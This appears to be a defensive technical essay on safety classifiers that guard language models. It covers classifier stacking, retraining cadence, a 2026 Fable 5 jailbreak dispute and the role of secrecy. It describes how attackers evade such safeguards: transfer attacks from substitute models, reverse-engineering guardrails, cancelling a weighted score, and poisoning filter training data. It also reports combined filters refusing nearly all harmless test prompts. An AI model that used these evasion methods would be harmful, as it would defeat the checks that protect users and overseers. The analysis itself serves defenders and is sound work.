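McKenzie and colleagues first recommend that defenders hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals from a classifier and from the guarded model should look alike, for example by having the guarded model write both. Response times can also reveal the layer, so the system should run every request through all of its stages, even after one has flagged it. To make attacks developed elsewhere less likely to work, they advise companies not to publish their safeguard models or closely related models, and not to offer them as a separate moderation service. They also suggest training safeguards on private data or building them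 from an unpublished model.

Some of this advice conflicts with other aims. An honest user whose chemistry question is blocked would like to know that a classifier blocked it, and Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when it reroutes a request. Strictly hiding a cascade's response time would mean running the compute-heavy classifier on every request, or delaying every reply as if it had run.

### Testing the assembled system

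Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much better a stack of safeguards works than its best member alone. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and ran an automated attack three times for each of 100 harmful requests. An attempt succeeded if a grading model judged the reply harmful. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, an ordinary guard model, cut this to 3%. Five of the other six made no measurable difference on their own.

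They then removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six as one system. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone, so the five extra layers lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points. In four tests of pairs, the second safeguard added no protection.

The stack also did worse than its parts had suggested. The attack had beaten all six safeguards separately on 47% of requests, ten points below its actual success rate against the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards interfering with each other, but chance variation between runs probably explains much of it. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model each succeeded on 74% of requests, but their correlation was only 0.62, so by the formula above both would succeed on about 67%. A forecast based on separate results would therefore be 7 points too low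 even for two safeguards that did nothing, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, results for separate layers are a poor forecast for the system, and the only reliable test is to attack the whole system.

The guard model's own result didn't hold up either against a different kind of automated attack, which got past it 19% of the time instead of 3% with about a thirtieth of the computation. One of the filters blocked every attack of one type and none of another. Two safeguards can therefore look complementary in one test and redundant in the next, so a measurement of their diversity means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

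### A probe and a text classifier

The best evidence for combining classifiers comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues tested three exchange classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from past red teaming, in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two were fine-tuned language models, one about three times the size of the other. The third was a probe on the internal activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4. They set every classifier and every combination to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so no combination could do better just by refusing more.

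The probe alone did nearly as well as the larger language model while using almost no compute. Averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone. Averaging the two language models' scores gave only a modest gain, although it took more compute. The probe probably helped more because its scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger model's scores than the smaller model's did, even though all three had learned from similar data.

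A probe reads the guarded model's activations, which give it different evidence from a text classifier. The classifier has to interpret a disguised exchange from the text alone. The guarded model must already have interpreted the request to answer it, and its activations may contain some trace of that interpretation. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it.

In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final score for exchanges that the probe passes on is

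0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The system takes about one-eighth as much compute to run as the earlier cascade of two language models, and about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

The 7,000 exchanges were a fixed set of past attacks, so nobody was trying to beat the combination. The attackers had never faced a probe and had no reason to look for ways around one, which alone could make its errors look less like a text classifier's. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. This matters less for the probe combined with the larger model, because equal weights did almost as well. The production system later faced human attackers, who found one serious weakness, but we can't tell from one event how much the probe contributed.

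The design also gives an adaptive attacker two ways to evade it that wouldn't work if the system blocked every exchange that either classifier flagged. First, if the probe's score is low enough, the second classifier never reads the exchange, so the attacker only has to evade the probe. The probe's threshold is strict enough to send 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Second, in a weighted average, one low score can cancel a high one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system blocks when the final score is above 0. If the second classifier gives 2, meaning an 88% chance that the exchange is harmful, and the probe gives −2, the final score is 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × 2 = −0.2, and the reply goes through.

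Google DeepMind's experience is similar. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built a cascade to catch prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower one, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and asks a language model only about the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The probe and Flash had different strengths:

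| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful request inside a very long text | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harm that emerges over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that a language model has disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A combination can use this kind of difference. But Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. In an extreme case, the better of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one 93% of the time, yet on Vicuna it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it.

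### Which differences are worth their false alarms

Combining classifiers seems to help most when they take different inputs. Anthropic measured this benefit for a probe and a text classifier, though only on past attacks. An exchange classifier and an output classifier also take different inputs, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test that pairing. Private training data and an unpublished base model may help against attacks developed elsewhere. A second language model with similar training adds less, even if it comes from another company.

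Each added classifier also brings its own false positives. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 5,000 of ten million harmless requests a day, a system that blocks any request flagged by either will wrongly block between 5,000 and 10,000, depending on how much their false positives overlap. With ten such classifiers, the total could reach 50,000.

Combined safeguards can also cause refusals that none of them would cause alone. Vicuna without safeguards refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, 60% of the prompts were refused with at least one of them. With all seven together, 83% were refused. On a second set of harmless prompts, the combined system refused 398 out of 400. Those prompts were chosen to be tricky, and no company would ship such a system, but the test shows that developers need to measure false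 positives on the whole system as well.

Anthropic's production system is far from that, although it refuses 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.036% for the earlier cascade without a probe. At ten million requests a day, that is 1,400 more refusals. The probe may not be the cause, since the figures come from different periods and guarded models. But Cunningham and colleagues did find that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did.

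A developer who can't accept more false positives has to make each classifier more lenient when adding another, and that can cancel the benefit. Suppose a single classifier misses 4% of attacks, and halving its false positives to make room for a second raises its misses to 6% (both figures are invented). Two such classifiers together miss 0.36% of attacks if their errors are independent and 3% if they share half of their misses. If they share two thirds, they miss 4%, the same as the single classifier, and if they share more than that, the developer would have done better to keep just one.

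## How often a classifier must be retrained

Any combination of classifiers is a fixed target for the attacker until somebody changes it. Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining worked against good word attacks. How often a classifier must be retrained depends on why it has gone out of date. Ordinary traffic tends to change over months, attackers can find a gap within days, and the developer chooses when to replace the model it guards.

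### Traffic that drifts

A classifier can go out of date even if nobody is trying to evade it, because new texts gradually stop resembling its training data. This is called drift, and malware researchers have measured its effect. *TESSERACT* (2018) re-examined three published detectors of malicious Android apps. Researchers had usually tested such detectors on a random sample held back from the training collection, which lets a detector learn from apps newer than the ones in the test. Tested this way, two of the detectors had F₁ scores of 0.91 and 0.83. (F₁ is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged apps that are malware and the share of malware that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1.) When the detectors learned only from older apps and were tested on newer ones, these scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

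To compare how well detectors last, the study uses a measure called area under time. If f₁, f₂, … f_N are a detector's scores in N successive months, then

AUT = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_(k+1)) ÷ 2,

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. This is the average height of a line that joins the monthly scores. A detector that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three months would get (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.7. After training on apps from 2014, the three detectors got 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64 over the following two years. The highest figure belongs to a neural network.

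Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious, in a longer study also titled *TESSERACT*. They found that performance can be up to 50% lower in practice than in biased tests, and that detectors need regular retraining to stay stable. Drift was less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files, so a rate measured on one kind of data is a poor guide to the rate on another.

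Evasion caused some of this ageing, since malware authors change their programs to escape detection. An output classifier for chemical weapons should age more slowly, because instructions for making a known nerve agent change little from year to year. Software vulnerabilities change faster. Harmless traffic also changes as people find new uses for chatbots, which would probably cause false positives. A developer can watch for both problems by having people label a sample of recent traffic every month, and retrain the classifier when the error rates rise.

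### A new guarded model

An output classifier learns from the replies of particular models, so it can become less accurate when developers replace the model it monitors. The new model may phrase things differently, or it may follow disguised requests that the old model would have garbled. Developers also have to retrain a probe for each new model, because the same pattern of activations can mean something different when the weights change.

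A more capable model also changes what is worth blocking. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere, so the company blocked nearly all biology requests at launch and sent them to a weaker model. The same boundary would have been needlessly strict for the weaker model.

Developers can do this kind of retraining in advance by holding a new model back until its classifier is ready, but they have commercial and practical reasons not to wait. Anthropic says that perfecting the biology classifier first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

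### From a discovery to a new classifier

Retraining is most urgent when attackers find a gap, but the developer can't start closing it until it learns that the gap exists. Outside researchers report some gaps, and developers can also look for harmful replies afterwards, using checks that are too slow to run while a user waits. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks, although the policy is unpopular with customers. An attacker who finds a gap, tells nobody and escapes these checks can keep using it.

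The developer then has to decide what the new classifier should block and turn that decision into training examples. For its biology update of August 2026, Anthropic revised the written rules from which it generates training data, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still generally catch dangerous material. This took several weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how long each step took, but rewriting rules and consulting experts are slow steps that more computers would not speed up.

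Checking a retrained classifier for false positives takes a lot of harmless text when the acceptable rate is very low. In a test on 10,000 harmless exchanges, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% flags about five. If retraining has doubled the rate, the new classifier flags about ten on average, but about 7% of the time it will flag five or fewer, and the developer may miss the change. With 100,000 exchanges, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. A developer with a popular product has that much traffic overall, but it may have far fewer examples from toxicologists, the users most likely to be wrongly flagged. Releasing the new classifier can be quick, because it runs on the developer's own servers and users don't have to install anything.

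### How long a gap stays open

A simple model shows how fast the whole cycle would have to be. Suppose an attacker needs T hours to find a gap, and every R hours the developer releases an update that closes it. If T is less than R, the attacker has a working attack for the last R − T hours of each cycle. The system is therefore exposed for a share of the time equal to

1 − T/R.

If T is at least R, the update arrives before the attacker has finished, and the share is zero. Paid testers took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness they reported in Anthropic's 2026 production system. With T = 30 and weekly updates (R = 168), the share is 1 − 30/168, or 82%.

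| Time needed to find a gap | Daily updates | Weekly updates | Updates every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 71% | 96% | 99% |
| 30 hours | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| 100 hours | 0% | 40% | 86% |
| 1,000 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Weekly retraining does little against an attacker who needs only a day or so. To cut the 82% to 40%, a developer can either make gaps take 100 hours to find or release an update every 50 hours. Making gaps harder to find looks more realistic, given how long Anthropic's updates have taken.

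The model treats T as a fixed number of hours on the clock. The testers' 30 hours were hours of work, and one person working eight hours a day would need about 78 hours on the clock to do them, which lowers the share for weekly updates to 54%. A team working in shifts would not have that delay. Discovery is also partly luck. If the attacker is equally likely to succeed in any hour, and T is only the average, the exposed share becomes

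1 − (T/R) × (1 − e^(−R/T)).

For T = 30 and weekly updates, this is still 82%. For daily updates, it is 31% instead of zero, because some attackers succeed by luck on the first day. Therefore, no update schedule removes the exposure completely.

The model also assumes that each update closes the gap. Suppose that it does so only with probability c. Whenever an update fails, the attacker starts the next cycle with a working attack, and the exposed share rises to

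1 − c × T/R.

With c = 0.5 and weekly updates, the system is exposed 91% of the time. If the developer never learns of the gap and closes it only by accident, c may be close to zero, and the system is then exposed nearly all the time.

Finally, the model assumes the attacker starts over after every update. In practice, attackers keep what they have learned. If the second search takes 5 hours instead of 30, weekly updates leave the system exposed 97% of the time. Searches may also get longer as the easy gaps run out. If every weekly update made the next gap take 10% longer to find (an invented figure), T would pass 168 hours after 19 updates, and from then on each update would arrive before the attacker found a gap.

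A developer doesn't have to wait for a fixed date to retrain the classifier. If the attacker takes T hours to find an evasion and the fix arrives D hours later, the system is exposed for D ÷ (T + D) of the time. With T = 30, a fix that takes one day leaves the system exposed 44% of the time, and one that takes two weeks leaves it exposed 92% of the time.

The harm a gap allows depends on how long an attacker needs to use it, as well as how long it stays open. A weekly update that arrives 138 hours after an attacker finds a gap would cut off someone who needs 150 hours of answers, though they could resume if they found another gap. But it would come too late to stop someone who needs only one answer. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Rapid Response* that relying on fast retraining alone may be inadequate when one harmful reply can do serious damage.

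### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues tested how much a developer can learn from a single observed attack. They started with one successful example of each of six published kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, with different harmful requests. The researchers used these to retrain Llama Guard 2 as an input classifier for three models, and adjusted its threshold so that it refused about as much harmless traffic as before.

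The researchers used another language model to judge what share of new attempts got a harmful reply. Retraining cut this share by 99.6% on average for further attacks of the same six kinds, and by 93.6% for variants that the researchers had altered to resemble an attacker's next move. When the classifier was retrained without the imitations, the average success rate over both groups was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

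A cheaper method, in which a language model writes text patterns for a filter to match, did nearly as well against repeats of the observed attacks but got noticeably worse against the variants. A developer who tested such a quick patch only on the reported attack could overestimate how well it works.

These results support the assumption that one update can close a gap, but give less support to the assumption that the attacker then has to start again. After a 93.6% cut in its success rate, a variant that used to work half the time would still work about 3% of the time. If the tries were independent, 50 of them would have an 80% chance of producing at least one success. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so nobody was looking for what the retrained classifier had missed. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it.

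Two other details make the results look somewhat better than they would be in use. The researchers assume that the developer has already noticed the successful jailbreak, but noticing it may be the slowest step. Llama Guard 2 was also trained on harmless conversations from the same collection that the researchers used to measure refusals, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why refusals rose so little.

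### Training against the next move

A developer could instead train against attacks that nobody has made yet. The spam filter in the earlier worked example blocks a message if its word weights add up to more than 4. Its designer might foresee that spammers will pad their messages with "meeting", "attached", "Tuesday" and "thanks", and set the weights of those four words to zero because spammers can easily add them. The padded message then scores 6.5 instead of 3.5, and the filter blocks it.

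The change can block legitimate email even if no spammer ever tries the trick. Suppose a real mortgage adviser sends a client an email containing "refinance", "offer", "click" and the same four harmless words. Under the old weights the email scored 2.5 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 3.0 = 1.7, and the filter delivered it. Under the new weights it scores 4.7, and the filter blocks it. The spammer can also respond by describing the loan without the word "refinance", which the designer did not plan for.

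Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) tested this approach on 40 days of website data in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*. Their detectors were decision trees, which classify a site by asking yes-or-no questions about features such as the length of its address. An attacker who knew the detector could change a site's features until the tree labelled it harmless. The team then made such changes themselves, trained more detectors on the altered examples, and had all the detectors vote. This worked well, and accuracy rose with the number of training rounds. When the defender didn't know how the attacker would adapt, the best policy was to train against the most thorough form of adaptation studied, which builds on all the earlier rounds.

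The defender had a large advantage in that experiment, because the researchers gave it the same methods for altering websites that the attacker had. Without that advantage, training on expected attacks can fail. In Šrndić and Laskov's results for PDF files, it worked against the expected attack but failed against theirs. Anticipating attacks is therefore most useful when the developer can list the attacker's likely moves. Peng and colleagues combine anticipation with reaction by waiting for one real example and then training on many guesses about what might follow. That seems the better approach for language models, because there are too many possible rewordings to list in advance, but a real attack shows which ones to start with.

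### The Fable 5 case

The events of June 2026 show what can happen between the discovery of a bypass and its fix. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

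*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call arranged for another purpose with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

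On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night, three days after the launch.

The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a description of the controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging. David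 Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the concern.

They also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Officials said it gave access to dangerous abilities, and one told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said anyone could find them with other public models. In Anthropic's later tests, three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security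 expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the model had only done what people defending software need it to do.

Anthropic's account of what the bypass had produced is more convincing than the government's, since Anthropic named the models it tested and the government's letter gave no technical reasons. But testing that output cannot show what a more determined person might have got from a much stronger model with the same bypass. Anthropic answered that the bypass reached only into its safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. That is plausible, but outsiders would need to see the classifiers and the report to check it.

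The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. According to the same reporting, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no company can currently build. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and *Fable's return and fallout* quotes Lutnick's letter as citing "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised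 in return to look for and address security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has given no figure for variants of the technique, and Peng and colleagues found the protection weaker against variants.

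Eighteen days passed between the order and the end of the controls. Part of that time was spent on negotiation, so the retraining took at most that long. If the model had stayed online, D in the exposure formula could have been more than two weeks. Withdrawing the model reduced the exposure to zero but also cut off every legitimate user, a far more drastic response than most gaps would justify.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks to decide how urgently to fix them. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe kind, the company would start putting temporary measures in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A minor one could presumably wait for the next regular update. The Amazon bypass,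 as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first two criteria, but the dispute with the government was largely over whether to accept that description.

### What an update can break

A retrained classifier will miss some attacks that the old one caught. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 1% of 10,000 known attacks. If their misses are independent, about 99 attacks that the old version blocked will get past the new one, even though the measured miss rate is the same. An attacker who keeps a list of failed attempts can send them again after each update. Developers can limit this by keeping every known attack in both the training data and the tests. They can't do this for attempts they never recognised as attacks, including those that the old classifier blocked but nobody reviewed.

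Retraining also often increases false positives. Anthropic accepted more of them on routine coding and debugging when it closed the Amazon bypass, and said it would reduce them later. Doing so will require another round of retraining, which could again let an old attack through.

Retraining can also let attackers influence the classifier's weights, which they can't do when the classifier is fixed. In the worked example, "refinance" had a weight of 2.5 because it appeared in 2.4% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail. Suppose the filter learned from 100,000 legitimate messages, 200 of which contained the word. If an attacker got about 1,000 more messages containing it into the legitimate training mail, the word would appear in 1.2% of that mail and its weight would fall to about 0.7. The same messages could also include other words that get the spammer's mail flagged, which would lower those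 words' weights too.

This attack works only if the attacker can get examples into the training data. A classifier that learns automatically from its own verdicts allows this, as Graham-Cumming's experiment with a self-training filter showed. A developer can mostly prevent it by reviewing the data or paying people to write it, but updates then take longer. Careful review matters more with rapid response, because a language model turns each observed example into about 1,000 training examples. If somebody reported an ordinary chemistry question as a jailbreak and nobody checked, the classifier could learn to block similar questions.

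Every update carries these risks, so they add up faster when updates are frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that each update had a 2% chance of causing a serious fault that testing missed. A developer who retrained every week would have a 65% chance of at least one such fault in a year, compared with 8% for a developer who retrained four times a year. It therefore makes sense to release narrow fixes as soon as possible after a serious discovery, and to retrain more broadly only when drift or a new model requires it.

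A developer can also choose whether slow retraining hurts legitimate users or helps attackers. Anthropic started with a biology classifier that blocked almost everything and spent the next two months learning what it could safely allow. The delay kept useful answers from students and doctors, but it did not give attackers more time to exploit a gap. In cybersecurity, the company had to close a gap after launch, so every day of delay with the model online would have helped anyone who knew about it.

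## What secrecy protects and for how long

Retraining a classifier makes an attacker's knowledge of it out of date, while secrecy is meant to keep the attacker from getting that knowledge. Secrecy takes little effort, and companies that run classifiers usually keep some details private. How long a secret lasts depends mainly on whether people can work it out by using the system.

### Five things a developer can hide

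| What the developer hides | What ordinary use reveals | What it takes to replace |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | How the classifier treats each text, but not the weights themselves | Retraining, which has taken weeks |
| The training data and rules | Which subjects and wordings it blocks | New rules or data, then retraining |
| The threshold | Which texts fall on either side of it | Changing one number |
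| The existence of a classifier | Refusals that the guarded model would not have made | Building a different safeguard |
| The verdict | Whether an answer arrives | Nothing, since every attempt gets a new one |

The rules are probably the least valuable of these secrets. Sharma and colleagues printed the full rules for their chemical-weapons classifiers in an appendix, though they left out some details of their method "to preserve system security". Most people could have guessed the rules, which forbid help with acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals and allow school chemistry. The training examples would be more useful to an attacker, because they show which disguises the classifier has been trained on and therefore which ones it hasn't.

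Keeping the threshold secret gives little protection, even though the developer can change it in a moment. An attacker can succeed without knowing the threshold by finding a text that scores below it, and the developer can't lower it far without causing too many false positives. If it drops from 0.50 to 0.45, an attack that scores 0.30 still works.

Hiding which classifier a system uses matters most when anyone can download that classifier. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) queried their test chatbots from outside and determined without error whether each of four public guard models was checking the prompts. An attacker who knows which guard is in use can download it and study its weights. A developer who has trained a private classifier doesn't have this problem.

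The verdict of a classifier that blocks replies is hard to hide, because users notice when no answer arrives. The system could send a plausible but useless answer instead, but then honest users who triggered a false positive would get wrong chemistry answers without knowing it. If a monitor only alerts staff, its verdict can stay secret until somebody closes the account, but the user still gets the reply in the meantime.

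### A rule made for ciphers

Security engineers usually judge secrets by a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 for military ciphers. Under this rule, a cipher must not depend on secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version, in which security must lie only in the choice of key and designers should assume that everything else is public knowledge. Designers can make this assumption without publishing anything.

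Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget that Kerckhoffs's third requirement includes the correspondents' ability to change the key at will. An army that loses a key can choose another the same evening, but if it relied on a secret design and the design leaks, it needs a new cipher.

A modern encryption key is very hard to guess. If it consists of 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find the right one. The attacker also can't learn from a wrong guess how close it was, because with a good cipher, decrypting the message with a key that has 127 of the bits right still produces nonsense.

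A classifier's weights are a much weaker secret. They aren't random, because training pushes any two good classifiers towards similar decisions. Every verdict is evidence of what the weights do, and replacing them takes a lot of work. An attacker can do a great deal with even a rough copy of the classifier.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) turns Kerckhoffs's principle into two conditions for a secret in a machine-learning defence. The developer must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Weights meet neither condition, and a threshold meets only the first. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input can meet both. A fixed random number added to every score fails the second, because an attacker who sees a score and knows what it should have been can subtract to find the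 number.

The comparison with ciphers is somewhat unfair. Cryptographers can publish their designs because they have ciphers that stay secure when everyone knows how they work. Nobody has yet shown that a text classifier can withstand a determined attacker who knows its design, so a developer who gave up secrecy would lose some protection and get no equivalent in return. The principle that security should not depend on a secret design is still a good guide to testing, because a classifier that works only while its design is secret may stop working without warning.

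### Practising on a substitute

A rough copy is useful to attackers because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so an attack developed on one often transfers to another. An attacker can train a substitute, study it with full knowledge of how it works, and send the real system only the finished attack, as Šrndić and Laskov did with PDFrate.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can start with only the labels a classifier returns. They had three commercial services each train a classifier to read handwritten digits, then attacked the classifiers as outsiders. None of the services let customers see the trained model.

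One version of the attack on MetaMind's service began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They had the service label these and trained a substitute on the labels. They then used the substitute to make an altered copy of each image, choosing changes that its answer was sensitive to, and had the service label the copies too. Each round doubled the collection, so after six rounds it held 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 images.

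With the finished substitute, they altered 10,000 ordinary test images according to

x* = x + ε × sign(∇c),

where ∇c is the gradient of the substitute's error. Every pixel becomes lighter or darker by ε, whichever makes the substitute more wrong. With ε = 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, people could still read the digits. MetaMind's classifier, which was about 95% accurate on ordinary digits, got 78.72% of the altered ones wrong. That rose to 84.24% when the researchers began with 150 images from a standard collection instead of their own drawings. After only 800 queries to each service, similar attacks fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

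The substitute built from trackpad drawings read only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, and the researchers never found out what kind of model Google used. Three of them reported in a companion paper that attacks transfer between quite different kinds of model (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). Secrecy about the design did have some effect, though the researchers considered it limited. In one test on a local classifier, 76% of the attacks transferred from a substitute with the same architecture, compared with 43% to 66% from eight substitutes with other architectures.

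Their tests of defences help to separate secrecy from robustness. When they trained a classifier to resist small changes (ε = 0.15) and attacked it with larger ones (ε = 0.3), an attacker who had its weights fooled it only 10% of the time, but attacks from a substitute model fooled it 39% of the time. The training had hidden which changes would fool the classifier without removing its mistakes, and the substitute revealed those changes. Training on changes of the larger size reduced the mistakes themselves, and both attacks then succeeded only about 1% of the time. These were quick, one-step attacks, so a better one might have done more damage.

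These results are old, and the attackers had an easier task than someone facing an output classifier, because they could submit any image directly and any wrong digit counted as a success. For current text safeguards, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that substitutes matched the rules of three commercial systems at a rate above 0.92 for under $85 in fees. That rate measures agreement with a whole system, including its guarded model, not success in evading it.

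In tests by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, an attack developed on another system and transferred to the target succeeded on 33% of requests, less than half the rate of one developed on the target itself. Denying attackers access to the target while they developed the attack therefore helped considerably. But the operator of a public chatbot can't do that, because anyone can open an account and collect verdicts.

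### Two defences that relied on secrets

Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Both detect prompt injection, so the results show what a secret can add to a defence but not how well an output classifier would work.

MELON runs the model twice, first with the user's real request and then with a harmless request to summarise what the first run found. If the model tries to take the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading, and MELON flags it. An automated search with no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find attacks that worked only in the first run. With full information about the design, the search succeeded 95% of the time.

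Secrecy therefore raised the share of failed attacks from 5% to 24%. This helps a company defending one particular target, but it helps much less against an attacker who can choose among many victims. That attacker would need to attack an average of 1.3 victims per success (1 ÷ 0.76) instead of 1.05. MELON's designers had also published how it works, so only an attacker who hadn't read their paper would have been limited to the 76% success rate.

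The second defence, Data Sentinel, uses a secret much more like a cryptographic key. It asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails, the text has evidently changed what the model is doing, and Data Sentinel flags it. A developer could change the key as often as they liked. Nasr and colleagues still got past the defence in every case, and the attack they published does not use the key. The attacker only had to redirect the model's main task without stopping it from repeating the key, so keeping the key secret did not make the defence secure.

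### Randomising and rotating classifiers

Fresh randomness can meet both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions, so a developer might add some to a classifier to make old verdicts less useful. The simplest way is to vary the threshold, but this can backfire. Suppose the system draws a new threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for every reply, and an attacker has two harmful texts that score 0.57 and 0.52. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would block both every time, so the attacker couldn't learn which was closer to passing. With the random threshold, the first passes 15% of the time and the second 40%. About 25 tries of each are usually enough to tell them apart, so the attacker can learn which text scores lower, which the developer was hiding. The random threshold also lets through texts that the fixed one would always block.

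The developer could instead train several classifiers and choose one at random for each request. If an attack evades only one of five, it gets through 20% of the time and has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The attacker would be blocked four times on average before the first success, which matters only if the company counts blocks. Running all five classifiers and blocking any request that at least one of them flags would stop this attack, but it would take more compute and produce more false positives.

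If each account has its own classifier, an attack that one person publishes may not work for others. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes image classifiers that each contain a secret key, which changes how the classifier calculates its answer. The aim is to stop an attack developed on one classifier from transferring to another with a different key. Someone who can query a particular classifier can still find an attack on it, so the method protects against low-effort attacks on many systems at once, but much less against a patient attacker with one target. The paper also acknowledges that giving every unit its own key would be impractical in cheap mass-market products.

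Rotation, in which the developer swaps in another classifier on a schedule, limits how long an attacker's knowledge stays useful. The exposure formula from the discussion of retraining applies here too. If an attacker needs 30 hours to find a gap and the developer rotates every 48 hours, the system is exposed 1 − 30/48 = 38% of the time, provided that no attack works on the next classifier. If a third of attacks carry over, the share rises to 58%. Rotating every two days for a year without reusing a classifier would require training and testing 183 of them. With only ten, the first returns after 20 days, and an attacker who recorded the old attack can use it again.

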